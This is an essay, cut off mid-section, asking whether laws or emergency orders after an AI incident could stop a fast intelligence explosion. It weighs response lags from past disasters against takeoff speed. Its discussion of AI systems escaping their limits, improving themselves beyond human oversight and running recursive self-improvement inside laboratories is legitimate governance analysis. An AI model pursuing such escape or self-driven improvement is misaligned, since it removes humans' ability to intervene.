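# Would legal restrictions after an AI incident come in time to stop a fast takeoff?

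## The argument that restrictions would arrive too late

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of very rapid progress in artificial intelligence (AI), during which AI systems build successively better AI systems and human engineers contribute less and less. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Thorstad, a philosopher sceptical of the hypothesis, lists Good, the AI researchers Ray Solomonoff and Stuart Russell, and the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom among its defenders.

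Most doubts about the intelligence explosion hypothesis are technical, but one is political. According to this objection, even if an explosion is possible, some AI system will do serious harm well before it finishes, without ending human control. The public will become frightened, and governments will stop the research. The reply is that governments are slow and an explosion might be fast, so restrictions could arrive too late. Both parts of the reply are about how long something takes, which makes this dispute more tractable than most disputes about the future of AI.

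An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or escapes its limits without causing a catastrophe that ends human control. A warning shot is an incident serious enough to show the danger and early enough to leave time to act. A binding restriction is a law or official order that developers must obey, which excludes company pledges, pending bills and expert recommendations. An emergency order is a binding restriction that an official issues under an existing legal power. A moratorium is a temporary halt to an activity, by order, law or agreement.

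### How AI research could feed on itself

AI research is mostly done at a computer. Researchers propose a change to how a model learns, write the code, run the experiment on a cluster of chips, and use the result to decide what to try next. In automated AI research, AI systems do this work with little or no human labour. If each improved system then carries out the next round of research, the process is called recursive self-improvement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, uses the term "software feedback loop" for the case in which better algorithms and training methods can sustain this process without more chips.

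The loop might also die out. Suppose the first automated researchers build successors that perform twice as well, those successors improve the next generation by only a factor of 1.5, and the gain after that is smaller still. Progress would speed up briefly, then slow. Whether the loop accelerates or dies out depends on the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times AI software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI systems supply the effort, each doubling takes less time than the one before when r is above one, and more time when r is below one. Forethought puts the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even.

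Much of this could happen out of sight. Developers use their models inside the company before releasing them, and sometimes without ever releasing them, a practice known as internal deployment. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, describe a rapid takeoff as one that could run its course inside the laboratories before AI has had much effect on the economy. (Their report, for the research organisation RAND, is itself a small instance of automation: language models drafted most of the text and human researchers checked it.)

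### Chalmers's argument and its defeaters

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) restated Good's reasoning as a series of premises, so that an opponent has to say which one fails. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI before long, that if there is AI, there will soon be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++. He qualified each step with "absent defeaters".

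The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold gain. But if the gains halve each time, to 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent and so on, even infinitely many generations would raise intelligence by only about 21 per cent in total. Chalmers thought the thesis had some plausibility, but regarded such diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion.

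Chalmers stipulated that "soon" means within decades, though he allowed that "within years" would not be unreasonable. The difference hardly matters to his conclusion, but it matters a great deal here, because a legislature with decades to act has all the time it needs. The argument that restrictions would arrive too late therefore also needs a claim about speed, and Chalmers quotes a compact one from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work, as the workers experience them, and that the workers are themselves computer programs, so they work faster as computers do. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second one year, the third six months, and the total never passes four years. Physical limits would stop the series early, and Yudkowsky later dropped the estimate, but the example still shows how quickly the time to respond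 could shrink. Half of the four years has passed by the first doubling, and only one year remains after the second.

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Anyone who appeals to a defeater therefore concedes that the capacity exists. He calls a defeater situational when circumstances are unfavourable, such as after a global war or during an energy shortage, and motivational when the will is lacking or someone opposes it. Motivational defeaters include both disinclination and "active prevention" by legal, financial or military means.

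An accident followed by a public backlash is partly a situational defeater and partly a motivational one. A large enough accident would be situational, because it would destroy the means of doing research. An accident that left the laboratories intact could stop the research only by changing what people want and then what the law allows. That is active prevention, which Chalmers counted as motivational. He thought motivational defeaters the most likely sort, but he did not find it obvious that prevention could succeed indefinitely. He also reported that cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, in a discussion with him, agreed that the United States government would not try to prevent AI or AI+, because doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first.

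### The timing objection

The case against relying on a backlash runs as follows.

1. A backlash can stop an intelligence explosion only through binding restrictions that developers obey.
2. Between an incident and the day developers actually comply with such a restriction, some time passes. This is the response lag, L.
3. Between the full automation of AI research and the arrival of AI far beyond human ability, some time passes. This is the takeoff duration, T.
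4. When the incident occurs, a certain amount of time is left before the takeoff is complete. If L exceeds the time left, the restriction comes too late.
5. In a fast takeoff, L exceeds the time left.
6. Therefore, in a fast takeoff, a backlash fails.

The second and third premises mainly introduce the two durations, and the fourth is close to a truism. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must therefore dispute the first premise or the fifth.

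The first claim is a little too strong, because frightened investors can withdraw their money, employees can refuse to work, and a company can halt its own research without being ordered to. However, a voluntary halt binds only those who choose it, and a competitor who carries on gains ground. A public backlash might also keep AI out of hospitals and schools for years while research continued. Sarma and colleagues list backlash among the reasons AI might spread slowly through the economy, which they treat separately from how fast laboratories improve their systems.

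The fifth premise is an empirical claim about the time left after an incident, which can be longer or shorter than T. An incident that occurs before AI systems have fully automated the research leaves all of T plus the interval before full automation, while one that occurs midway through T leaves only part of it. A warning shot, by definition, comes early enough to be useful, but nothing guarantees that an incident will come that early. The end of the takeoff is also a generous deadline for restrictions. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an earlier point, the crossover, beyond which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own actions. After the crossover, stopping the human researchers' work would no longer stop progress, so restrictions would have to stop the AI systems themselves.

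### What people could do in a slow, moderate or fast takeoff

Bostrom measures a takeoff from the point when a machine roughly matches an ordinary adult in general intellectual ability to the arrival of "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined intellect of present-day humanity. T begins instead at the full automation of AI research, which might come well before or well after Bostrom's starting point. Bostrom sorts takeoffs by length and asks what people would have time to do in each class.

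A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. People could try one approach after another, train new experts, mount political campaigns, build new systems for monitoring AI research, and negotiate enforceable treaties. Bostrom expects that most preparations made before the takeoff would become obsolete because people would find better ones.

A fast takeoff, at the other extreme, lasts minutes, hours or days. Bostrom writes that "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost", and that the outcome depends on what people have put in place beforehand. At the slower end of this range, somebody might still carry out an elementary or preplanned action, which he compares to opening the briefcase that holds a head of state's nuclear codes.

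In a moderate takeoff, lasting months or years, people would have some chance to respond, but little time to analyse the situation or solve difficult coordination problems. They could not build new political systems or surveillance regimes in time, though they could adapt existing ones. A project might stay secret throughout. But if intelligence agencies were already watching for an intelligence explosion, the host state could nationalise or shut down any project that showed signs of beginning one. Bostrom also expects turmoil, which might either prevent an orderly response or make possible measures that would be too radical in calmer times.

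Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a takeoff fast if it takes months, weeks or days, and slow if it takes years or decades, so a six-month takeoff is moderate in Bostrom's terms and fast in theirs. This difference matters because the timing objection depends on the takeoff's length. The objection holds for a takeoff that is over within a week, unless the incident came long before, and fails for one that lasts several decades. Evidence about how quickly governments act can change the answer only for takeoffs lasting from some months to a few years.

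Bostrom thought a slow takeoff improbable, though he admitted that nothing in history outside myth and religion resembles the faster kinds. In *Superintelligence 6*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, the organiser, a sympathetic reader, reconstructs his argument in ten steps and finds it unconvincing, mainly because it assumes that intense research effort around the human level would either set off explosive growth or bring the crossover close. Published estimates of T still range from weeks to more than a decade.

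The objection also has some support when T is fairly long, because institutions do not speed up along with the technology. Forethought illustrates this by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. It would be as if technology had kept its usual pace while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers might help with the thinking, but treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and Forethought doubts that even superintelligent AI would necessarily shorten the process dramatically.

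### What the response lag contains

A legal response to an AI incident requires six steps. Somebody must detect the incident, and somebody must disclose it to the authorities or the public. Investigators must attribute the harm to an AI system rather than a careless employee, a human intruder or an ordinary software fault. Legislators or officials must decide on a restriction. The restriction must then enter into force, and developers must comply with it.

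Detection and disclosure take almost no time when an AI system blacks out a city, but they may take very long when the system is in internal deployment, where the only witnesses work for the company and the company has reasons to keep quiet. Sarma and colleagues note that the laboratories own the most informative data on AI's part in AI research. Attribution is also slow, because people argue about it. The same researchers observe that AI systems have passed one remarkable threshold after another without any single one prompting a dramatic change of policy, partly because experts disputed at the time what each of them meant. An accident with victims would presumably focus attention better than those achievements did, but it would also bring in lawyers to dispute the cause on behalf of their clients.

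L would be the sum of the stages if they followed strictly one after another, but some can overlap. When the victims are the first to notice, detection and disclosure may be a single event. Legislators can draft a bill while investigators are still at work, and an official with the right powers can order a precautionary halt before anyone has settled the cause. An emergency order can take effect as soon as it is signed, so that decision and entry into force coincide. Developers can also comply early if they expect a law. But someone must detect an incident before anyone can disclose it, and developers have no legal duty to obey a restriction until it is in force.

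Public discussion most often conflates the last three stages. Suppose an incident occurs on 1 February, and a legislator introduces a bill on 1 March to halt large training runs, the long computations that produce new models. The head of state signs it on 1 September, but it takes effect on 1 January because the legislature wanted to give companies time to adapt. The largest developer corresponds with the regulator about what counts as "large", then shuts down its run on 1 February. The lag is one month if measured to the bill's introduction and seven if measured to the signature, but for stopping a takeoff, the relevant lag is the full twelve months until the shutdown. The developer may lawfully continue for the first eleven of those months, and once the bill looks likely to pass, it has a strong reason to hurry.

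## How long new laws took after past disasters

No legislature has yet had to stop an intelligence explosion, so the evidence on the response lag comes from other industries. The table below lists six American statutes, two treaties and two laws that legislatures passed unusually fast. The lag runs from the disaster, or from the day a slow-moving harm became public knowledge, until the law was signed or adopted. The last column shows when people had to start obeying some of the main provisions, which is closer to what L measures.

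| Disaster | Law or treaty | Signed or adopted | Lag | When main duties began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, first reports 11 October 1937 | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | 25 June 1938 | 8 months | New drugs: at once. Most other rules: 1939–40 |
| Thalidomide, West German withdrawal in late November 1961 | Drug Amendments | 10 October 1962 | 10 months | Proof that already approved drugs work: October 1964 |
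| Bhopal gas leak, 2 December 1984 | Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act | 17 October 1986 | 22 months | First yearly reports on toxic releases: 1 July 1988 |
| Exxon Valdez oil spill, 24 March 1989 | Oil Pollution Act | 18 August 1990 | 17 months | Spill-response plans: about August 1993. End of single-hull tankers: 1 January 2015 |
| Enron bankruptcy, 2 December 2001 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act | 30 July 2002 | 8 months | Executives' certification of accounts: August 2002. Audits of internal controls: November 2004 |
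| Lehman Brothers bankruptcy, 15 September 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act | 21 July 2010 | 22 months | Ban on banks trading for their own profit: July 2015 |
| Sinking of the Titanic, 15 April 1912 | Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea | 20 January 1914 | 21 months | Never fully in force, because of the First World War |
| Chernobyl reactor accident, 26 April 1986 | Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | 26 September 1986 | 5 months | 27 October 1986 |
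| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | USA PATRIOT Act | 26 October 2001 | 45 days | Banks' programmes against money laundering: April 2002 |
| Christchurch mosque shootings, 15 March 2019 | New Zealand's Arms Amendment Act | 11 April 2019 | 27 days | Ban: next day. End of the amnesty for handing weapons in: 20 December 2019 |

The six American statutes were signed 8 to 22 months after the disasters that prompted them, with a median of about 14 months. But few of these laws ordered anyone to stop an activity. After a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, Congress required American plants to tell the public which toxic chemicals they release. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting fraud, Congress made executives certify their companies' accounts. A halt to AI research would cost AI companies much more than either of these requirements cost the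 companies they covered, and AI companies would presumably fight it harder.

The sedative thalidomide shows how much time can pass before the date from which the table counts. It went on sale in West Germany in October 1957, and its maker withdrew it four years later, after doctors had connected it with severe birth defects. It caused more than 10,000 such defects worldwide. About 20,000 Americans had taken it by 1962 in what amounted to an unregulated clinical trial, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The lag to the American amendments is ten months in the table, but it is five years if counted from the first sale and under three months if counted from July 1962, when the Washington Post reported how close the drug had come to American pharmacies. It would be similarly hard to choose a starting date for AI incidents that come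 to light slowly.

The Titanic convention took over a year longer to agree than the Chernobyl one, and it demanded more. It set detailed rules for lifeboats and radio watches, which applied to other countries' ships as well as a state's own. It was due to take effect in July 1915, but by then most of the signatories were at war, and its successor came into force only in 1933. After Chernobyl, states promised little more than to tell one another promptly about a nuclear accident that might send radiation across a border. Negotiators could build on guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published, and the convention needed the consent of only three states to come into force. A treaty that halted AI research in rival countries would resemble the Titanic convention more than the Chernobyl one, and would be harder to agree than either.

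The two fastest laws show that a legislature can act within weeks when nearly all its members agree. The US Senate passed the PATRIOT Act by 98 votes to 1, and New Zealand's parliament banned most semi-automatic weapons by 119 to 1. Both legislatures had older ideas to draw on. The Justice Department had wanted many of the new surveillance powers for years, and a New Zealand review had recommended tighter control of military-style weapons in 1997. Organised resistance was also weak, since the American law mostly expanded state powers and New Zealand has no large arms industry. AI companies, by contrast, are rich and can appeal to the fear of foreign rivals that Chalmers met at West Point, an argument New Zealand's gun owners did not have.

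### The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug against infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a deadly poison, and the company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, before sending out 633 shipments. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats. Selling an untested or toxic drug was not illegal at the time, according to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), a history written for the magazine of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA could pursue the product only because it was sold as an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none.

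Roosevelt signed the new law eight months after the first reports, but the bill was by then five years old. Cavers, who helped draft it, recounted its history in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. The drafters began work in late March 1933 and finished in under three months. Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced the bill on 12 June 1933 and later admitted that he had not read all of it beforehand.

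Drug makers, food companies and publishers who depended on their advertising then tried to change the bill's text. Cavers thought there was seldom any doubt that some law would pass. The industries had reason to fear that blocking any law would alienate their customers, so they sought one that would satisfy the public and leave their practices largely alone. This is more discouraging than simple obstruction, because a frightened public may not be able to tell a strong restriction from a weak one.

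Three disputes took up most of the time. Makers of patent medicines wanted to stop the FDA from seizing a mislabelled product in many places at once. The Federal Trade Commission, which already policed advertising, lobbied to keep the FDA out of that area. Apple growers, whose fruit carried traces of lead and arsenic from insecticides, wanted courts to be able to overrule the government's experts on how much residue was safe. The Senate passed a version in 1935 and the House passed another in June 1936, but the House rejected the compromise between them a day later, by 190 votes to 70, because of the dispute over the control of advertising. The Senate passed the bill again in March 1937, and it was in a House committee when the elixir reached the shops.

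The deaths helped move the stalled bill forward and led lawmakers to add a clause to it. Cavers observed that even the strict 1933 version would probably not have prevented the disaster, although it would have given the FDA a better legal ground for seizing the drug. Within weeks, Copeland proposed barring companies from selling a new drug until the government had found it safe. The Senate passed his proposal without debate in May 1938, and a House committee put a similar clause into the main bill.

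The old disputes over the bill continued after the deaths, according to Cavers, although Ballentine wrote that most had been resolved by 1937. In March 1938, five months after the deaths, the opponents of FDA control over advertising won for good. Apple growers then persuaded a House committee to let any one of more than 80 district courts block a regulation throughout the country. The Secretary of Agriculture replied that he would rather keep the old law than accept the new one with that provision. The House passed the bill with the provision on 1 June, negotiators from the two chambers softened the provision, and Congress finished work on the bill on 13 June.

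### The Oil Pollution Act of 1990

The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska on 24 March 1989 and spilled almost 11 million gallons of crude oil. Eight days earlier, Representative Walter Jones had introduced the bill that became the Oil Pollution Act, according to the timeline in the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *30 Years Ago*.

In *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation* (1989), Jones recalled that his committee had held its first hearings on such a bill fourteen years before and had approved one in every Congress since. The aim was to replace a patchwork of federal and state laws with one system, in which spillers would be liable for the damage and a fund financed by the oil industry would pay whatever they did not. The House passed a version in five Congresses and the Senate passed two, but the two chambers could not agree on whether the federal law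 should override state laws, some of which were stricter.

The oil legislation also stalled for other reasons. In 1978 the Senate passed its bill ten days before the session ended, which left no time to reconcile it with the House's. In 1980 the discovery of buried chemical waste at Love Canal, in New York State, drew attention away from oil. Congress created a fund for cleaning up hazardous waste, but negotiators dropped the oil provisions from that bill to get it passed. From 1981 to 1984 the Reagan administration opposed creating an oil fund. In 1986 Congress agreed on a tax to finance the fund, but made the tax conditional on a further law that it then failed to pass.

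Spills continued throughout this period. The Argo Merchant leaked an estimated 8.5 million gallons off Massachusetts in December 1976, the Amoco Cadiz lost 68 million off Brittany in 1978, and a blown-out Mexican well, Ixtoc I, released at least 125 million from June 1979. The Ixtoc spill was more than ten times as large as the Exxon Valdez spill, but Congress still did not pass the bill. It reacted far more strongly to televised images of oil on an American shore than to a larger spill elsewhere. American policymakers might likewise respond less strongly to an AI incident abroad than its severity warrants.

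Ramseur (2010), speaking for the Congressional Research Service in *Testimony of Jonathan Ramseur*, told the Senate that after the Alaskan spill, members of Congress "faced great pressure to overcome these disputed issues". The law still took 17 months. The Senate passed a bill in August 1989 and the House passed one in November, by 375 votes to 5, but talks between the chambers then stalled. In June 1990, a column in the *Oil & Gas Journal*, *Watching Washington Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers* (Crow, 1990), suggested that new accidents off New York and Galveston might push Congress to finish the bill. Both chambers approved the final text unanimously, and President Bush signed it in August.

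The Sarbanes-Oxley Act has a similar history. The reform had slowed by the early summer of 2002, when the telephone company WorldCom admitted to a huge accounting fraud of its own. President George W. Bush signed the law 35 days later. If a legislature needs a second incident to complete a reform that the first one prompted, the wait for that incident becomes part of L. In a fast takeoff, the second incident might not come in time, or might be one that nobody could recover from.

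Starting from scratch after the disaster, each law would have taken longer than the actual lags of 8 and 17 months, because the bargaining had begun years before. Each would also have taken less time than the full histories of about 5 and 15 years, because for most of that time nobody in charge treated the matter as urgent. Drafting was quick in 1933 and quicker still for the new-drug clause of 1937, but bargaining with those who stood to lose was slow. A disaster can shorten that bargaining, but in both cases the parties had already spent years narrowing their differences. The 1962 drug amendments were also a pending bill when thalidomide became a scandal. The lag after an AI incident would therefore depend a good deal on how far a suitable AI bill had already advanced.

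### From signature to compliance

The clause on new drugs and the rules on dangerous drugs took effect the day Roosevelt signed the 1938 law. Companies had a year to comply with most of the law. Two days before that year was up, the U.S. Congress (1939) postponed some labelling and other provisions to January 1940, and it told the Secretary of Agriculture to allow until July 1940 for certain labels that companies had already printed. The response lag for those labels was therefore close to 33 months, compared with 8 months for the rules that took effect at signing.

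The Oil Pollution Act was slower by design. Environment Hawaii's *Congress Gets Tough On Spillers* describes the schedule for the spill response plans the act required of ships. The government had two years to write regulations, the industry had six more months to submit plans, and the Coast Guard had another six to review them. If every deadline was met, the first ship would sail under an approved plan in about August 1993, more than four years after the Exxon Valdez ran aground.

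The Act also required new tankers to have double hulls, which put a second layer of steel between the oil and the sea. The Coast Guard published interim design standards in August 1992 and final ones in *Double Hull Standards for Vessels Carrying Oil in Bulk* (1995). Existing single-hull tankers could keep operating, some until 1 January 2015. NOAA's *A Final Farewell to Oil Tankers with Single Hulls* (2014) explains that converting old ships was difficult and scrapping them quickly would have disrupted world shipping. In 2004 one of those ships, the Athos I, hit an underwater anchor near Philadelphia and spilled over 263,000 gallons of crude oil. Oil spills declined after 1990, but the National Academies' *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) concluded that the tanker provisions could not be the cause, because so little of them had yet taken effect.

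In these laws Congress treated new products more strictly than existing ones. In 1938 it required approval for new drugs at once but let old labels stay in use. In 1962 it gave makers of drugs already on the market two years before they had to show that the drugs worked. In 1990 it required double hulls on new ships but let existing ships stay in service as they aged. There are decent reasons for this, since people have invested in existing products under the old rules and others depend on them. But a legislature that did the same after an AI incident would restrict future systems first and leave those already in use for later, even though those would be the ones to worry about in a takeoff.

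Sometimes companies cannot comply with a law until an agency has written the forms. The first reports under the chemical right-to-know law were due on 1 July 1988, 20 months after it passed. More than 19,000 manufacturing plants filed over 74,000 reports, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 2015). The delay can be longer when a law creates a new body. According to EPA's *EPCRA Milestones Through the Years (Text Version)*, in 1990 Congress authorised a board to investigate chemical accidents, and it began operating in January 1998.

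The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, measured how long the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) took to set rules on workplace hazards such as dangerous machinery and toxic dust. Its report, *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), covers all 58 significant standards that OSHA completed between 1981 and 2010. Each standard took between 15 months and 19 years, and the average was 93 months (seven years and nine months). On average, 39 of those months came after OSHA had published a proposed text. Standards completed in the 1980s took an average of 70 months, compared with 118 in the 1990s and 91 in the 2000s.

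GAO counted from when OSHA publicly announced work on a standard, so its figures exclude any time an accident took to get the agency's attention. Officials and outside experts blamed the delays on the growing number of procedural steps, changes of priority, and the unusually strong evidence that courts demand for OSHA's rules. OSHA moved faster when a statute or a court set a time frame, but those nine standards still took 55 months on average, compared with about 100 for the other 49. For at least three of the nine, Congress also excused the agency from some of the usual procedures.

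OSHA has a reputation for slowness and covers nearly every industry in the country, so its average isn't a reliable forecast for AI. Still, the figures suggest that the delay depends heavily on how a law is written. If a statute contains a prohibition that people can obey just by reading it, compliance can begin almost at once, as it did with new drugs in 1938 and executives' signatures in 2002. If the statute tells an agency to decide what counts as dangerous, people must also wait for the agency's rules. Adding OSHA's 55 months to the median of 14 months for the famous statutes gives nearly six years. A ban on training any model larger than a specified one could avoid that second delay, provided that legislators can say how to measure a model, but a ban on "unsafe AI research" would need an agency to define "unsafe" first.

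### Disasters that produced no law

People usually compile tables like the one above by starting from important laws and looking back for the disasters that prompted them. For example, *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, an article in *Natural Resources and Environment*, describes a familiar pattern of crisis and legislative response in which Love Canal led to the hazardous-waste fund, Bhopal to the right-to-know law and the Exxon Valdez to the Oil Pollution Act. All three links are real, but a list compiled this way leaves out disasters after which Congress did nothing, and more accurate dates would not fix that.

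In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and released more than ten times as much oil as the Exxon Valdez. Congress passed three laws in response that year. According to *Oil Spills in US Coastal Waters* (2013), a summary by the Congressional Research Service, they mostly dealt with short-term matters and would have no lasting effect on how the country governs oil spills. Members introduced many other proposals, but attention had faded by the next Congress. Congress did not pass a May 2010 bill to raise the $75 million limit, unchanged since 1990, on what the operator of an offshore well must pay in damages.

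Even repeated disasters do not guarantee a new rule, as dust explosions in factories show. Fine dust from plastic, sugar or metal can ignite and destroy a building. A witness before the Senate HELP Committee in 2012 described two such explosions that had killed a total of 13 workers, after which federal investigators urged OSHA to write a rule. Two years after that recommendation, sugar dust killed 14 people at a refinery in Georgia. Three years later, iron dust killed five workers at another plant. There was still no rule when the witness spoke, and OSHA dropped the project in 2017. Governments can also respond to a disaster without restricting anything. After a fertiliser explosion killed 15 people in West, Texas, in April 2013, President Obama ordered the agencies concerned to form a working group.

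Leaving out disasters that led to no law makes the typical lag look shorter. Suppose a country has ten disasters, of which four lead to no law and six lead to laws after 8, 8, 10, 17, 22 and 22 months, the figures for the American statutes in the table. The median for the six laws is about 14 months. Counting the four failures as longer than any recorded lag raises the median to 22 months. With six failures instead of four, half the disasters would have no law, and there would be no median to report. The true share of failures is unknown because nobody keeps a list of laws that legislatures did not pass. GAO's figures avoid part of this problem by including every significant standard that OSHA finished, famous or not, but they leave out unfinished work. In 2012, for example, OSHA had been working for 15 years on a standard for silica, a dust that scars the lungs, which it did not finish until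 2016.

Hindsight also affects the choice of starting date, because nobody can know during a crisis whether this accident will finally produce a law or only precede the one that does. We count from the Exxon Valdez spill because the Oil Pollution Act followed it, which gives a lag of 17 months. Someone who expected the Argo Merchant spill to produce that law, as Jones's committee had some reason to in 1977, would have waited almost 14 years. Similarly, an EPA page, *Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA) Enforcement*, traces the right-to-know law to a movement of labour unions and local residents that was already under way when Bhopal made its demands urgent.

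A table of statutes also leaves out action by officials, and this omission works in the opposite direction. A legislature may pass nothing because officials have already dealt with the danger. For example, the US government halted deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico within six weeks of the Deepwater Horizon explosion, without any new law.

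## How fast governments act under powers they already have

The deepwater halt needed no new law because the Secretary of the Interior already had the power to suspend work on an offshore lease that threatened serious harm. Most emergency powers work the same way. A legislature decides in advance which official may act, what that official must first find to be true, and what he or she may then order. Legislators do the slow bargaining when they pass the statute, often years before anyone knows which companies it will affect, so after an incident the official only has to make the finding and sign the order.

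An emergency order can also avoid much of the delay that comes after a law is signed. An American agency that makes a general rule must normally publish a draft, collect comments and answer them, which is part of the reason OSHA's standards took so long. An order addressed to particular companies usually escapes that procedure. However, the order must rest on an official's finding, and a company that loses money can ask a court to review whether the official had evidence for it and stayed within the statute. Legislatures rarely face so strict a test when they pass a law.

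The table shows what happened to four such orders. For the last one, the time runs from a warning to officials, because nobody had reported any harm.

| Activity halted | Incident to order | Order to compliance | How long the order held | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US civil aviation, 2001 | 1 hour | 2½ hours | 2 days for airlines | Officials reopened the airspace under new security rules |
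| Older German nuclear reactors, 2011 | 3 days to the announcement, 7 to the order for Biblis A | Same day at Biblis A | 3 months | The order expired, and a permanent law followed |
| US deepwater drilling, 2010 | 5 weeks | As soon as each well was safe to leave | 4½ months, with a 20-day gap | Officials lifted it seven weeks early |
| Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | 1 day | Under 5 hours | 18 days | Officials lifted it after the company changed its safeguards |

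### The grounding of aircraft on 11 September 2001

The first hijacked airliner hit the World Trade Center at 8:46 a.m. on 11 September 2001, and the second hit at 9:03. Controllers in Boston and New York stopped departures in their own regions, and at about 9:25 the national command centre of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped take-offs across the country. According to the 9/11 Commission, the centre's staff learned from news reports at 9:42 that an aircraft had struck the Pentagon. Ben Sliney, on his first day as national operations manager, then ordered every aircraft in the air to land at the nearest airport, without waiting for his superiors to approve.

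Nobody had given such an order before, but about 4,500 aircraft landed without an accident, and the sky was clear of civilian flights soon after noon. More than 200 flights bound for the United States landed in Canada instead.

Sliney could act within minutes because the law already gave the FAA control of the national airspace, and pilots already had to obey air traffic controllers. He also didn't need to find out who the hijackers were or how many aircraft they held, because that uncertainty was itself a reason to order every aircraft to land.

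The Secretary of Transportation let airlines fly again on 13 September under stricter security rules, though Reagan National Airport in Washington stayed closed until 4 October. The shutdown was too short for lawsuits to affect it, but it was expensive. On 22 September President Bush signed a law that gave airlines $5 billion in compensation and offered up to $10 billion in loan guarantees, partly for the shutdown and partly for the collapse in bookings after the attacks.

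### Germany's nuclear moratorium of 2011

An earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan on 11 March 2011. On 14 March German Chancellor Angela Merkel announced a three-month moratorium on her government's recent decision to let the country's reactors run longer. The next day, after meeting the premiers of the states with nuclear plants, she said the seven oldest reactors would shut down for the same three months.

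In Germany the states supervise nuclear plants, so the binding orders had to come from them. The states relied on a section of the Atomic Energy Act that lets a supervisor temporarily stop a reactor if its condition breaks the law or could endanger people through radiation. On 18 March, Hesse's environment ministry sent its order for the Biblis plant, owned by the energy company RWE. RWE shut down Biblis A that day and kept Biblis B, already off for maintenance, out of service.

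RWE sued on 1 April. Because the ministry had not declared its order immediately enforceable, the lawsuit suspended it. RWE could in principle have restarted Biblis A, but it did not. Company managers could see that the government had turned against the older reactors, and a restart three weeks after Fukushima would have been very bad public relations. The state therefore got compliance partly through its legal power and partly through political pressure, which the lawsuit could not suspend.

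Parliament meanwhile prepared a permanent law, which the Bundestag passed on 30 June by 513 votes to 79. It took effect on 6 August, just under five months after the earthquake. The law permanently closed the seven reactors and an eighth, Krümmel, and set closing dates for the other nine, the last at the end of 2022. The moratorium had expired in June, about seven weeks before the law took effect, but the operators kept the reactors off until then. Like the fast laws of 2001 and 2019, this one drew on older work, since a previous government had legislated for a nuclear phase-out in 2002.

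In February 2013, Hesse's highest administrative court ruled the Biblis order unlawful because the ministry had issued it without hearing RWE first and had not shown that the conditions in the Atomic Energy Act applied. The accident in Japan had not changed the condition of the reactors at Biblis. The Federal Administrative Court refused to allow an appeal that December, and RWE then sued for €235 million in damages. By then the reactors had been off for almost three years, so the ruling could affect who paid damages but did not restart them.

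### The deepwater drilling moratorium of 2010

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded on 20 April 2010. The Interior Department already had the power to suspend drilling, but President Obama first asked Interior Secretary Ken Salazar for a safety report within 30 days. On 27 May, Obama announced a six-month moratorium, and Salazar issued the order the next day. The moratorium covered new wells in water deeper than 500 feet and stopped work on 33 rigs as soon as crews could leave each well safely. Wells already producing oil could continue.

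Companies that supplied boats and services to the rigs, led by Hornbeck Offshore Services, sued. On 22 June Judge Martin Feldman, in New Orleans, blocked the moratorium. He accepted that the department could suspend dangerous drilling, but found that it had not explained why one failed well made all the others dangerous, or why the danger began at 500 feet. The safety report had also given the impression that outside engineers endorsed the six-month halt, but the draft they reviewed did not include it, and some of them objected publicly.

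The ruling did little to restart drilling. Salazar said the same day that he would issue a new order, and companies had little reason to resume work that they might soon have to stop again. On 8 July an appeals court declined to reinstate the first moratorium. Four days later Salazar withdrew it and issued a second, which covered much the same rigs but defined the forbidden drilling by the type of equipment instead of the depth of the water, and came with a longer explanation.

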